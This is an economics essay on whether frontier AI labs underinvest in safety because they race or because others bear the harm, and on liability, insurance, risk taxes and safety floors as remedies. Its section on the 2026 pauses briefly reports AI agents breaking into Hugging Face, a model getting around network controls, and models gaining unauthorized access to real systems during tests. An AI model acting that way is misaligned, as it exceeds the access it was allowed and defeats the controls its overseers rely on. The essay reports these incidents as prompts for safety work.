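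On Bostrom's assumptions, the public's hurdle is close to the 0.25 percent of the labs' common rule. If delay did the public no harm, it would be about 0.02 percent. The choice between these assumptions affects how far beyond the common rule society should go, but both figures are far below the racing hurdle, which is 8.25 percent, or 1.7 percent in the lower-risk case. Including the harm from delay also changes the split little, since the contest's average share stays at about half or less.

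### Reporting the split

One analyst could report that the contest explains 91 percent of the gap, and another, using the same simulation, that the shared-hazard externality explains 61 percent. Both would be right, because each removed a different cause first. Either number alone therefore reflects the analyst's method more than the labs' behavior.

The four catastrophe probabilities are more useful than any percentage share. Comparing 75 with 12 shows what would happen if labs stopped competing for the prize, and comparing 75 with 33 shows what would happen if each lab counted the danger to the others. Neither comparison requires deciding how to divide the joint effect. If readers want a single share, the analyst can add the average and explain that it divides the joint effect equally by convention.

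The analyst should repeat the exercise for several levels of risk, including one low enough that the method fails, and say which inputs are assumptions. The analyst should also say whose losses the estimate of the externality includes. If it leaves out the public's losses, it probably understates the role of external cost.

In Gan's model, the contest accounts for 39 to 91 percent of the added danger if the full-speed risk is 75 percent, and for 20 to 69 percent if it is 25 percent. These ranges depend on an assumed racing pace, and counting harm to the public would increase the share due to external cost.

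## Testing the diagnoses against what labs have done

Evidence on whether real labs are racing has to come from what they do, because Gan's model can't show this. The two diagnoses imply different answers to five questions.

| Question | If the cause is an external cost | If the cause is a race |
|---|---|---|
| Would the shortfall remain with a single developer? | Yes | No |
| Does safety effort fall when a rival draws near? | No | Yes |
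| Does safety effort rise with liability for harm to outsiders? | Yes | Hardly |
| Does the lab welcome a rule that binds everyone but refuse to move alone? | No, it resists both | Yes |
| Does the lab resist paying for harm to outsiders even when rivals would pay too? | Yes | No |

These predictions follow from the two-lab example at the start. In the external-cost case, a lab releases early with or without a rival, and would wait only if the law made it bear more than $30 million of the $100 million of harm. In the race case, a lab would wait if it had no rival. The lab already bears all the harm in this case, so liability can't increase its share.

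A rule that makes both labs wait leaves them better off in the race case and worse off in the external-cost case. Racing labs should also welcome a charge for harm to the public, provided little harm remains after testing. Suppose each early release in the race case did $90 million of harm, and both labs had to pay for it. Both would then wait and make $120 million each instead of $100 million, before paying for any remaining harm. Testing never removes all the danger, and if each lab still had to pay for more than $20 million of harm, it would lose money on the charge and might oppose it even in a race.

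A lab can also welcome a common rule because the rule hurts a competitor. Suppose a rule costs each of two large labs $20 million but drives a small competitor out of business, and each large lab then makes an extra $30 million from the competitor's former customers. Each large lab gains $10 million overall, even if the two were never racing. The tests will also give mixed results if a race and an external cost both cause a lab to underinvest in safety. Without rivals, for example, the lab would still underinvest, but by less.

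### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. In the 2025 version, Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

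Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". The old promise applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The new version lists the precautions Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do. It also recommends a more ambitious set to the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

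An appendix describes two situations in which Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It would delay if it had "clear evidence" that no competitor would soon have such a model, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It would also delay if it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model had contained the risk of catastrophe, and it needed the delay to match their protections. It does not promise to delay if its lead is small and even one rival is careless.

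Anthropic promises caution when it is far ahead or when its rivals are cautious, and otherwise leaves itself free to decide. This is close to what we would expect in a race. The promise to match careful rivals also fits a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma, because in a prisoner's dilemma Anthropic would do better by breaking it.

But the document states Anthropic's intentions. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it was not describing a precaution that a rival had already forced it to drop. Anthropic also increased its safety effort just after it weakened its promise, with the April freeze on training environments and the transfer of engineers to security work. And a company could blame its rivals even if it wanted to escape an expensive promise for purely commercial reasons.

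The new policy may produce better evidence. It requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. If Anthropic goes ahead despite high industry-wide risk, partly because other companies' systems are dangerous anyway, it must explain in the report how the comparison with competitors affected its decision. An assessor could use those explanations to see whether a rival's conduct had lowered Anthropic's standards.

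GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, concludes that it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. It also warns that other labs may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they did so without new evidence about the risks, that would support the race diagnosis.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, says that OpenAI may adjust its requirements for a particular kind of danger if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities of that kind and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously" confirm the release and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI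 developer", which OpenAI says is meant "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

Under this clause, OpenAI's safety effort can depend on a rival's, as it would in a race. But a regulator who cared about everyone might also relax the requirement. If criminals can switch to a careless rival's model, a safeguard that would have prevented $100 million of harm might prevent only $20 million, which may be less than the safeguard costs. The clause also depends on what a rival has released, so it would not apply just because a rival had caught up.

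OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival is a weak restraint by itself. Suppose four labs have safeguards rated 8 out of 10, and a fifth releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 3. If all four followed OpenAI's clause, each could drop to just above 3 and still be more protective than the fifth. The condition about overall risk would have to prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

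### When rivals draw near

The Decoder noted that OpenAI published the clause shortly after reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, released in March 2023. The Financial Times had reported that some testers now had only days, while one person who tested GPT-4 had six months. OpenAI had a clear lead in early 2023 and several close competitors by 2025, so the change fits the race diagnosis.

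Shorter testing could also have causes other than competition. OpenAI's framework relies heavily on automated tests, which can take less time than human testing without being worse. OpenAI also released models more often in 2025, so each may have differed less from the one before and needed less testing. To isolate the effect of competition, an assessor would need to compare similarly dangerous releases that faced different degrees of competition.

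Other evidence from the same period suggests the opposite. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That year, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models. Effort on a particular danger can therefore rise even as competition gets closer, at least once tests have raised concern about it.

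The differences between labs are also hard to explain by competition alone. Labs that compete in the same market and face similar laws received grades from C+ to F in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index. Differences in their resources and in their managers' concern about the risks probably account for part of that range.

There is no evidence of what a developer with no competitors would do today. The closest case is OpenAI's six months of testing GPT-4, but OpenAI expected competitors to follow. Even if it had expected none, six months could have been less than the social optimum.

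### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work without an agreement that the other would do the same. OpenAI did so after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic did so after finding that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests.

| Lab | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
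| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a model got around its network controls on September 20 | 11 days |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on August 31 |

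*Sources: OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and later statements by OpenAI, OpenAI and Anthropic.*

Neither company put a dollar figure on these pauses. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the cost of the computing it covers. A vice president quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* said researchers could not continue their work until it met the new requirements. OpenAI later also held back a finished version of its flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its requirements slow its releases.

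These pauses count against the simplest version of the race diagnosis, in which a lab never slows down unless its rivals do too. They don't rule out a race in which the danger to the lab itself has grown. In the opening example's race case, the lab releases early despite an expected loss of $50 million. If that loss rose above $70 million, the lab would wait even while its rival went ahead, though the competitive pressure would be just as strong.

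The labs may also have lost little ground by pausing. In Gan's model, a racing lab loses 2.75 percent of what it has at stake from a month's delay, so it would lose about 1.3 percent from a complete stop of two weeks. The real stops were partial, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping." OpenAI kept running smaller experiments, and it announced its two-week pause only after it was over, when a rival could no longer take advantage of it. Anthropic's pause overlapped with OpenAI's, so each lab slowed down while its closest competitor was also slowing down.

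In its first public response, Anthropic told Axios that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, but less than two weeks later it disclosed its own.

It is hard to tell whether the labs paused because they had come to bear more of the harm. In the one-lab model, the lab's spending depends on its share of the harm multiplied by its estimate of the probability of an accident. Its spending would rise from $1.6 billion to $3.0 billion if its share rose from 5 to 20 percent, or if its share stayed at 5 percent and its estimate rose from 10 to 40 percent. The incidents could have raised both the labs' estimates, by showing them how dangerous their agents were, and their shares, by making lawsuits, lost customers and government action more likely.

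Government pressure had been building before the incidents. Techzine's *OpenAI postpones GPT-5.6 and IPO* reports that in June the American government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages because of security concerns. In August, OpenAI told the White House that it would delay its Astra model, a decision an official described to Axios as voluntary (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). A lab that expects the government to block a dangerous release already bears a cost for the danger, even if no victim sues. Pressure from AI company employees may also have mattered. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the pauses to a public letter from employees.

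The pauses are little evidence about the effect of liability itself. OpenAI's two-week pause and the start of its 11-day stop both came before the California lawsuit of September 29. The company may have expected to be sued, but nobody has shown that it stopped for that reason.

A later delay at Anthropic is harder to attribute to an accident. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would postpone pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next flagship model, by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying the delay "was not caused by any safety incidents". Anthropic planned to use the time to strengthen safeguards, and was moving more than 100 employees to safety, security and compliance work, on top of dozens already moved. It continued smaller experiments. At the rate in Gan's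 model, a lab that delayed for a full six weeks would lose nearly 4 percent of what it has at stake.

Anthropic's six-week delay is the best evidence that a lab will slow down alone before anything goes wrong. But Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market 11 days earlier, so it could afford the delay more easily than most rivals. Amodei also used the announcement to ask for a federal law. In September, the investor and former Trump official David Sacks had dared the labs to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their calls for pacing would look like "another bid for regulatory capture" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The delay is a more believable answer to that charge because it was expensive, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would accept a much longer one.

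Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, which means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the industry, which means agreeing on a process that prevents a race to the bottom. In 2026, it did some pacing of its own and asked for industry-wide pacing through a mechanism that outsiders could verify. OpenAI similarly supported coordination while pausing work unilaterally. Both labs therefore welcomed a common rule, as the race diagnosis predicts, but they were also willing to take some steps alone.

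### What the labs lobbied for

A lab's position on a bill is useful evidence because the bill would affect its profits. California's SB 1047 of 2024 was an unusually good test because a lab's American rivals could not have escaped it. The bill would have applied to every developer of very expensive models that did business in the state. It would have required safety plans and yearly outside audits, and let the state's attorney general sue developers whose violations caused serious harm.

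OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked for amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

If fear of rivals was the main thing keeping all these labs from investing more in safety, they should have welcomed a rule that bound everyone. Three of the largest opposed it, which favors the external-cost diagnosis. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a lab might want a common rule but think this one badly designed, or prefer one national law to many state laws.

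Anthropic's amendments are harder to interpret. Anthropic wanted the state mainly to hold developers liable after a catastrophe, and to do less policing of safety plans beforehand. A lab that expects to be careful has good reason to prefer this, because its careless rivals would pay more in damages. But a judgment-proof lab does too, because its limited assets cap the damages it can pay, while it would have to pay for audits every year.

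California passed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Lawmakers removed a requirement for outside audits before passing the bill. Anthropic endorsed it, while OpenAI urged the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. Anthropic already published a safety plan, so supporting the bill required little of the company and is weak evidence for or against either diagnosis.

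An Illinois bill came closer to isolating the question of who pays. SB 3444 would have protected developers from liability for catastrophic harm caused by their models, as long as they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. The bill would have protected OpenAI's rivals too, so OpenAI could not have been trying to avoid a cost that its rivals would escape. The external-cost diagnosis predicts that a lab would support protection even when its rivals also receive it. OpenAI said it supported approaches that reduce serious risks while keeping the technology available, but a lab worried only about falling behind would not have needed the protection.

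The labs' positions on national rules have changed. In 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to shield companies from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation, while Anthropic opposed a proposal to ban such laws for ten years. By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all endorsed slower development, and in November Amodei asked for mandatory audits and a regulator that could ban a release.

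Racing labs would want such rules, but so would labs that wanted to protect themselves. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it doesn't choose. A single federal law would also be cheaper to follow than many state laws, and a large lab can spread the cost of an audit over far more sales than a small one can. An assessor can learn more about a lab's motive from the details of the rules it supports. A lab that wants to stop a race should support limits that burden it and bind its strongest rivals, while one that wants to keep out competitors should prefer licenses and paperwork that its strongest rivals can easily afford.

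### A comparison from structural biology

The evidence from AI labs lacks a good comparison group. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found one among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. These scientists compete to publish a structure first, and they deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that records objective measures of each structure's quality.

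Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about a protein beforehand to predict how much attention its structure would attract. Scientists working on structures predicted to attract more attention faced more competition, finished faster and produced lower-quality work.

Projects on important proteins took less time as well as producing lower-quality work. If these proteins were harder to study, that could explain the lower quality, but harder projects should take longer. Hill and Stein also found that the link between a project's potential and its speed and quality was weaker among scientists in structural genomics groups, whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first.

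This second comparison also helps separate a race from an external cost. A poor structure can mislead other researchers, who have no say in how carefully it is made, whichever group produces it. That external cost therefore can't easily explain why the two groups behaved differently. The groups may still have differed in equipment, funding or methods.

In an earlier version of the paper, Hill and Stein estimated that improving the low-quality structures had cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the database began in 1971. The prize for publishing first, which caused the rush, was fairly modest. In a separate study of the same field, they found that teams beaten to publication received about 20 percent fewer citations.

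The study is good evidence that people rush when others might finish first, even for a moderate prize, but it can't show how large the effect is at an AI lab. A careless lab risks a catastrophe that would also hit the lab itself, which should make it more careful than a biologist, who faces no such danger from publishing a poor structure. The lab also has much more money at stake, which should make it hurry more. Biologists rarely see how close their rivals are, whereas AI labs can follow each other's releases.

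### The evidence on each question

| Question | Main evidence | Which diagnosis it favors | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the shortfall remain with a single developer? | Anthropic promises to delay if it has a clear lead. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for months when it was ahead. | Race | Very weak, since no lab has been without rivals |
| Does safety effort fall when a rival draws near? | OpenAI reportedly shortened its reviews as rivals caught up, but several labs added safeguards against biological weapons. Structural biologists rushed contested projects. | Race | Good in structural biology, weak for AI labs |
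| Does safety effort rise with liability? | The main pauses of summer 2026 began before the California lawsuit, and the labs may have reacted to the danger itself. | Neither | Almost no evidence |
| Does the lab welcome a common rule but refuse to move alone? | Anthropic made its strictest promises depend on rivals, and leading labs endorsed a slower pace. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also paused work alone. | Race, in part | Moderate, though self-interest could explain the endorsements |
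| Does the lab resist paying even when rivals would pay too? | OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and backed protection from liability in Illinois. Anthropic gave SB 1047 qualified support and opposed the Illinois bill. | External cost for OpenAI, less so for Anthropic | Moderate, from only a few bills |

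## Designing standards, liability and fines for an external cost

A government that wants a lab to take into account the harm it does to outsiders can make the lab pay after an accident, charge it for the risk beforehand, or set a minimum safety standard. Any of these can work on one lab at a time, because a lab that ignores harm to outsiders would do so regardless of what its rivals do. The best choice depends on how much the government knows about the danger and whether the lab could pay for the damage from an accident.

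### Making the lab pay after an accident

In the one-lab example, an accident would do $1,000 billion of harm. The lab bears 5 percent of that harm and spends $1.6 billion on safety, less than the socially optimal $4.6 billion. If the law raised the lab's share to 30 percent, the lab would spend about $1.8 billion more. The chance of an accident would fall from 2 percent to 0.3 percent, and expected harm would fall from $20 billion to $3.3 billion.

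The lab would still spend about $1.2 billion too little on safety. Spending that additional amount would lower expected harm by only another $2.3 billion, so a government can still get most of the benefit even if it can't make the lab pay for all the harm.

American law makes even a 30 percent share hard to reach. Victims usually have to prove negligence, which means naming a reasonable precaution the lab failed to take. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, courts do not count refraining from building the system as a precaution. Under strict liability, the lab would pay for the harm it caused no matter how careful it had been. Courts could apply this rule by treating the development of unpredictable AI as an abnormally dangerous activity.

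The law professor Gabriel Weil adds in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that negligence law requires only well-established precautions. Strict liability also gives a lab a reason to look for new ones, which matters when nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) offers a more hopeful view of negligence claims, arguing that a court may treat a government framework, or a lab's own public safety commitments, as evidence of what reasonable care requires. A lab that breaks its promises would then be easier to sue, though this also gives labs a reason to promise less.

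Neither rule helps if the lab is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the damages it owes. The lab in the example has only $50 billion, so it couldn't pay $300 billion, its 30 percent share of a $1,000 billion accident. Liability works better for smaller accidents. If the accident would do $100 billion of harm, the lab could pay its 30 percent share of $30 billion. It would then spend $1.1 billion on prevention, compared with nothing if its share were 5 percent.

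### Damages for near misses

To address this problem, Weil proposes making labs pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. When a system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have done far more, courts would add punitive damages for the larger danger. The lab would then pay before a catastrophe could bankrupt it or disable the courts.

In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial and recruits 100 people through deception and coercion. Each suffers $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Divided among the 100 victims, that would give each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

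That award gives the lab the right incentive only if a near miss was certain to come first. If the lab saw a 10 percent chance of such a lawsuit, a $2 billion award would add only $200 million to its expected costs. The award would have to be $20 billion to add the full $2 billion. If the chance were below 4 percent, the award would have to exceed the $50 billion that the lab in the example owns. Weil accepts that his proposal works poorly if labs expect few near misses.

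A lab might also prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil would therefore tie damages to how much the cheapest precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk, but a jury would find that hard to judge.

Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. They normally require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award a large multiple of the victim's actual loss. In Weil's example, the multiple is 200. Courts also have no precedent for basing damages on injuries that never occurred. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change these rules, and a statute would also let labs know in advance what they might owe.

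Weil's critics Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would use liability mainly to fill gaps until regulation is in place. By his account, they argue that liability can't deal with very large harms, that legal doctrine changes too slowly, and that some developers will irrationally go ahead despite the threat of a lawsuit. They also worry that strict liability would hinder innovation.

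Weil replies that regulators must estimate the same risks, but earlier and with less information than a jury that has seen a system fail. This is a good answer for systems that fail in small ways first, but it doesn't help with a system whose first serious failure is a catastrophe.

### Compulsory insurance

A law could require a lab to insure itself against accidents it can't pay for. If the insurer charges more for riskier systems, the lab pays for the risk before an accident happens. Weil proposes that the required coverage increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. A lab couldn't release a model unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it at an affordable price, or its investors to put up enough capital instead.

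The insurance market limits how much liability a lab can cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of liability cover. If the lab in the example added that to its own $50 billion, the share of a $1,000 billion accident that it could pay for would rise from 5 to 7 percent. Even if the insurer priced the risk perfectly, the lab would spend only about $0.3 billion more on safety.

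According to the paper, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay a $20 billion claim themselves, but many start-ups probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from investors. These judgments are based on the companies' finances in 2025, before Anthropic raised money on the stock market.

The paper therefore predicts that insurance will help mainly by changing how labs behave. Insurers can inspect labs, fund safety research and refuse cover. They may also correct the overconfidence of a young industry's founders. The paper proposes compulsory cover for catastrophes only, since existing policies almost always exclude disasters such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Ideally, the insurer would be a mutual owned jointly by the labs, which would give each a financial reason to watch the others. The paper also proposes barring labs from using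 insurers that they own alone. Its author works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though the company did not fund the research.

Insurance can also make a lab less careful. Suppose a lab could afford to pay for a $20 billion accident that had a 10 percent chance of happening without precautions. If the lab were uninsured, it would spend about $0.7 billion on prevention, which would reduce expected harm from $2 billion to $1 billion. If an insurer covered the whole loss for a flat premium because it couldn't tell how careful the lab was, the lab would spend nothing on prevention and expected harm would stay at $2 billion. The paper acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged clients to complete checklists rather than reduce risk.

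### Charging for the risk in advance

The paper suggests that the government could act as insurer where commercial insurance runs out, and charge premiums that reflect the danger. These premiums would in effect be a tax on risk.

Suppose the government charged the lab in the example a tax equal to a quarter of the expected harm from its system. The lab already bears 5 percent of that harm, so it would now bear 30 percent and would spend $3.4 billion on safety, as it would under stronger liability. The tax would come to about $0.8 billion, which the lab could afford, although it could never pay $300 billion after an accident. Even if the government underestimated the danger by half, the lab would still spend $2.9 billion on safety.

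To have this effect, the tax must fall when the lab becomes safer. A tax on revenue would leave safety spending at $1.6 billion, because no precaution would reduce the bill. Governments could easily measure and tax computing power, but a careful lab would pay as much as a careless one of the same size, and would also pay tax on the computing power it used for safety research.

Weil doubts that a government could measure the risk itself. A carbon tax works because every ton of carbon dioxide does roughly the same damage, but nobody can say how much danger one decision at an AI lab adds. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) favor AI taxes in general but call estimates of catastrophic risk "inherently speculative". Electricity and water are much easier to tax because utilities already meter them.

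Faivre and Cen also see taxes as a way to pay for inspectors and auditors. Even a tax that did little to change a lab's behavior could therefore help enforce a safety floor. In the United States, Congress can also pass a tax with a simple majority, while most other laws may need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes.

### Requiring a safety floor

A safety spending floor of $4.6 billion would close the whole gap in the example. A real standard should require results instead, such as tests a model must pass, because a lab can easily relabel other spending as safety.

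Nobody will set the floor at exactly the right level, but in this model setting it too high costs less than setting it too low. A floor $1.6 billion too low would cause a net loss of about $2.4 billion, because the extra harm would exceed the savings, while a floor $1.6 billion too high would cause a net loss of about $0.8 billion. The comparison leaves out what customers lose when a product arrives late.

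In Tsoy's model, minimum safety levels raise investment by both the AI provider and the firms that use its AI, but strict levels lower their profits and might make the provider leave the market. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, weak rules could reduce safety. Tsoy doesn't find this effect, but leaves out catastrophes.

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four conditions for choosing between liability and rules set in advance.

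| Condition | What it favors | A frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | Liability if the company does, regulation if the government does | The lab knows its own models best, though OpenAI's staff missed warnings before the attack on Hugging Face |
| Can the company pay for all the harm? | Regulation if it can't | Yes for an accident like the Hugging Face attack, no for a catastrophe |
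| Might it escape a lawsuit? | Regulation if it might | Often, when the harm is spread thinly or its source is hidden |
| What does each approach cost to run? | The cheaper one | Courts act only when someone sues, but a regulator would have only a few labs to supervise |

These conditions mostly favor liability when an accident has an identifiable victim and the lab is solvent, but they favor regulation for a catastrophe, because the lab's better knowledge does little good if the lab has no financial reason to act on it.

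*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. Regulation alone falls short because the regulator doesn't know how risky each company is, and liability alone is too weak because companies may avoid a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

Suppose a regulator supervises two labs and can't tell which is more dangerous. Without precautions, one has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion accident and the other a 10 percent chance.

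| Policy | Safer lab spends | Riskier lab spends | Expected harm | Spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs bear 5% of the harm, no floor | 0 | 1.6 | 25.0 | 26.6 |
| Labs bear 30%, no floor | 0.4 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 10.5 |
| Labs bear 5%, best single floor | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 9.9 |
| Labs bear 30%, lower floor | 1.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| Social optimum | 1.6 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 8.2 |

*Illustrative figures from the one-lab model, in billions of dollars.*

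A spending floor alone makes the safer lab spend $2.4 billion more than is worthwhile. When both labs also bear 30 percent of the harm, the regulator can set a lower floor that suits the safer lab, and the riskier lab chooses to spend more than the floor requires. If the riskier lab couldn't pay 30 percent after an accident, a tax on risk could replace liability.

### A charge or a fixed requirement

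A regulator that acts in advance can set a price and let the lab decide how much safety to provide, or it can fix the amount. In 1974, Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, showed that the two work equally well if the regulator knows everyone's costs. If it doesn't, the advantage of a price over a fixed amount is approximately

Δ = *σ*² · (*B*″ + *C*″) / (2 · *C*″²).

*C*″ is how quickly the cost of each further unit of safety rises. *B*″ is how quickly the benefit of each further unit changes, and is negative because that benefit falls. The variance *σ*² measures the regulator's uncertainty about the cost. When Δ is negative, a fixed requirement is better.

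Suppose safety is measured in weeks of testing, each week costs the lab $2 million more than the one before, and the regulator's estimate of the weekly cost is typically wrong by $10 million. If the regulator charges a price for each skipped week, a lab whose costs are $10 million a week higher than expected will stop testing five weeks earlier than the regulator expected.

How much this matters depends on how much harm the lost weeks of testing would have prevented. If each extra week prevents $6 million less harm than the week before, a fixed requirement is better by $50 million on average. If each extra week prevents only $1 million less, a price is better by $12.5 million, because a lab that finds testing unusually expensive should do less of it.

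The result also depends on what the regulator prices. If it could measure the probability of a $1,000 billion accident, every percentage point that a lab removed would be worth the same $10 billion, so a price would be better than a standard. In practice the regulator can observe only precautions, and their value can change abruptly. Security barely strong enough to keep thieves from copying a dangerous model is worth far more than security that is slightly weaker. Weitzman gives similar examples, such as a river that is just clean enough for swimming.

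Weitzman also notes that an inspector may be able to check cheaply whether a company has met a standard, even when measuring its pollution would be difficult or impossible. Similarly, it is far easier to confirm that a lab ran a required test than to measure its chance of causing a catastrophe.

The main advantage of a price is that companies that can reduce harm cheaply do more of the reduction. This matters most when many companies have costs that vary independently, but there are only a few frontier labs, and they use similar methods. A minimum standard therefore looks better than a tax for catastrophic risk, while a tax suits harms that can be measured. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) found that the rule for choosing between prices and quantities still holds for each government acting alone when pollution crosses borders, provided their uncertainties are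 independent. A state could therefore choose between a tax and a minimum standard without first agreeing with its neighbors.

### An agreement that protects outsiders

Labs could also agree to a minimum safety standard. If they negotiated only with one another, they would aim for the safety level that is best for the labs as a group, which leaves out the public's losses. People outside the labs, or a regulator acting for them, therefore need a say in setting the standard.

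Outsiders also need the power to enforce an agreement among labs. When a lab skips a test that would have protected only the public, the other labs lose nothing, so they have little reason to complain. The agreement could give outsiders access to audit results and the right to sue, or let a regulator block a release.

Such an agreement can start with one lab, and it still helps if some labs never join. If there are five labs like the one in the one-lab example, and an agreement raises three of them to the social optimum, total expected harm falls from $100 billion to $43 billion. The benefit would be smaller if criminals switched to the other two labs' models or developers moved their work to a country without the rule, as Faivre and Cen warn may happen with a tax.

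### What the laws require

The laws in the table apply to developers of the most capable models. Only the European one comes close to setting a floor.

| Law | Main duties | Outside auditors | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable general-purpose models, reduce their systemic risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents | No general duty to hire them, but the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
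| California SB 53 | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents | No duty to hire them | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents | No duty to hire them | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

The two American laws mainly require disclosure. A lab that published a weak plan and followed it could comply without spending much more on safety. The European law requires labs to reduce the risks they find, but doesn't specify how much risk may remain.

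SB 813, a 2025 California bill, proposed that state-designated private bodies certify AI developers, who would then get some protection from lawsuits over injuries and property damage. An easily obtained certificate could reduce safety effort. In the one-lab example, a lab that bears 30 percent of the harm spends $3.4 billion on safety. If a certificate required only $3 billion and removed all liability, the lab would cut its spending by $0.4 billion. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. It did not require labs to hire an auditor, so it would help most alongside a law with that requirement.

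A fine works only if the lab expects it to cost more than compliance. In the one-lab example, a lab that ignored a $4.6 billion floor would save $3 billion in spending and take on about $1 billion in extra expected losses, for a net gain of about $2 billion. If the lab had $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million. That fine could enforce a floor of up to $2.9 billion if the lab were certain to be fined, and up to $2.5 billion if the chance were 50 percent.

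A $1 million fine would lead the lab to spend only about $45 million more on safety than it would without the fine. The increase is much larger than the fine because the first extra dollars save the lab nearly as much as they cost. These figures assume a single violation and no damage to the lab's reputation. The European Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal, which could cost a lab much more than the fine.

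### When the labs are also racing

A minimum safety standard achieves less when labs are racing, because they may respond by moving faster. Gan tests this by requiring all three labs in the takeoff model to put a larger share of their compute into safety research.

| Compute each lab must use for safety | Compute racing labs choose for capability research | Catastrophe probability while racing | Catastrophe probability with a common rule on research |
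|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

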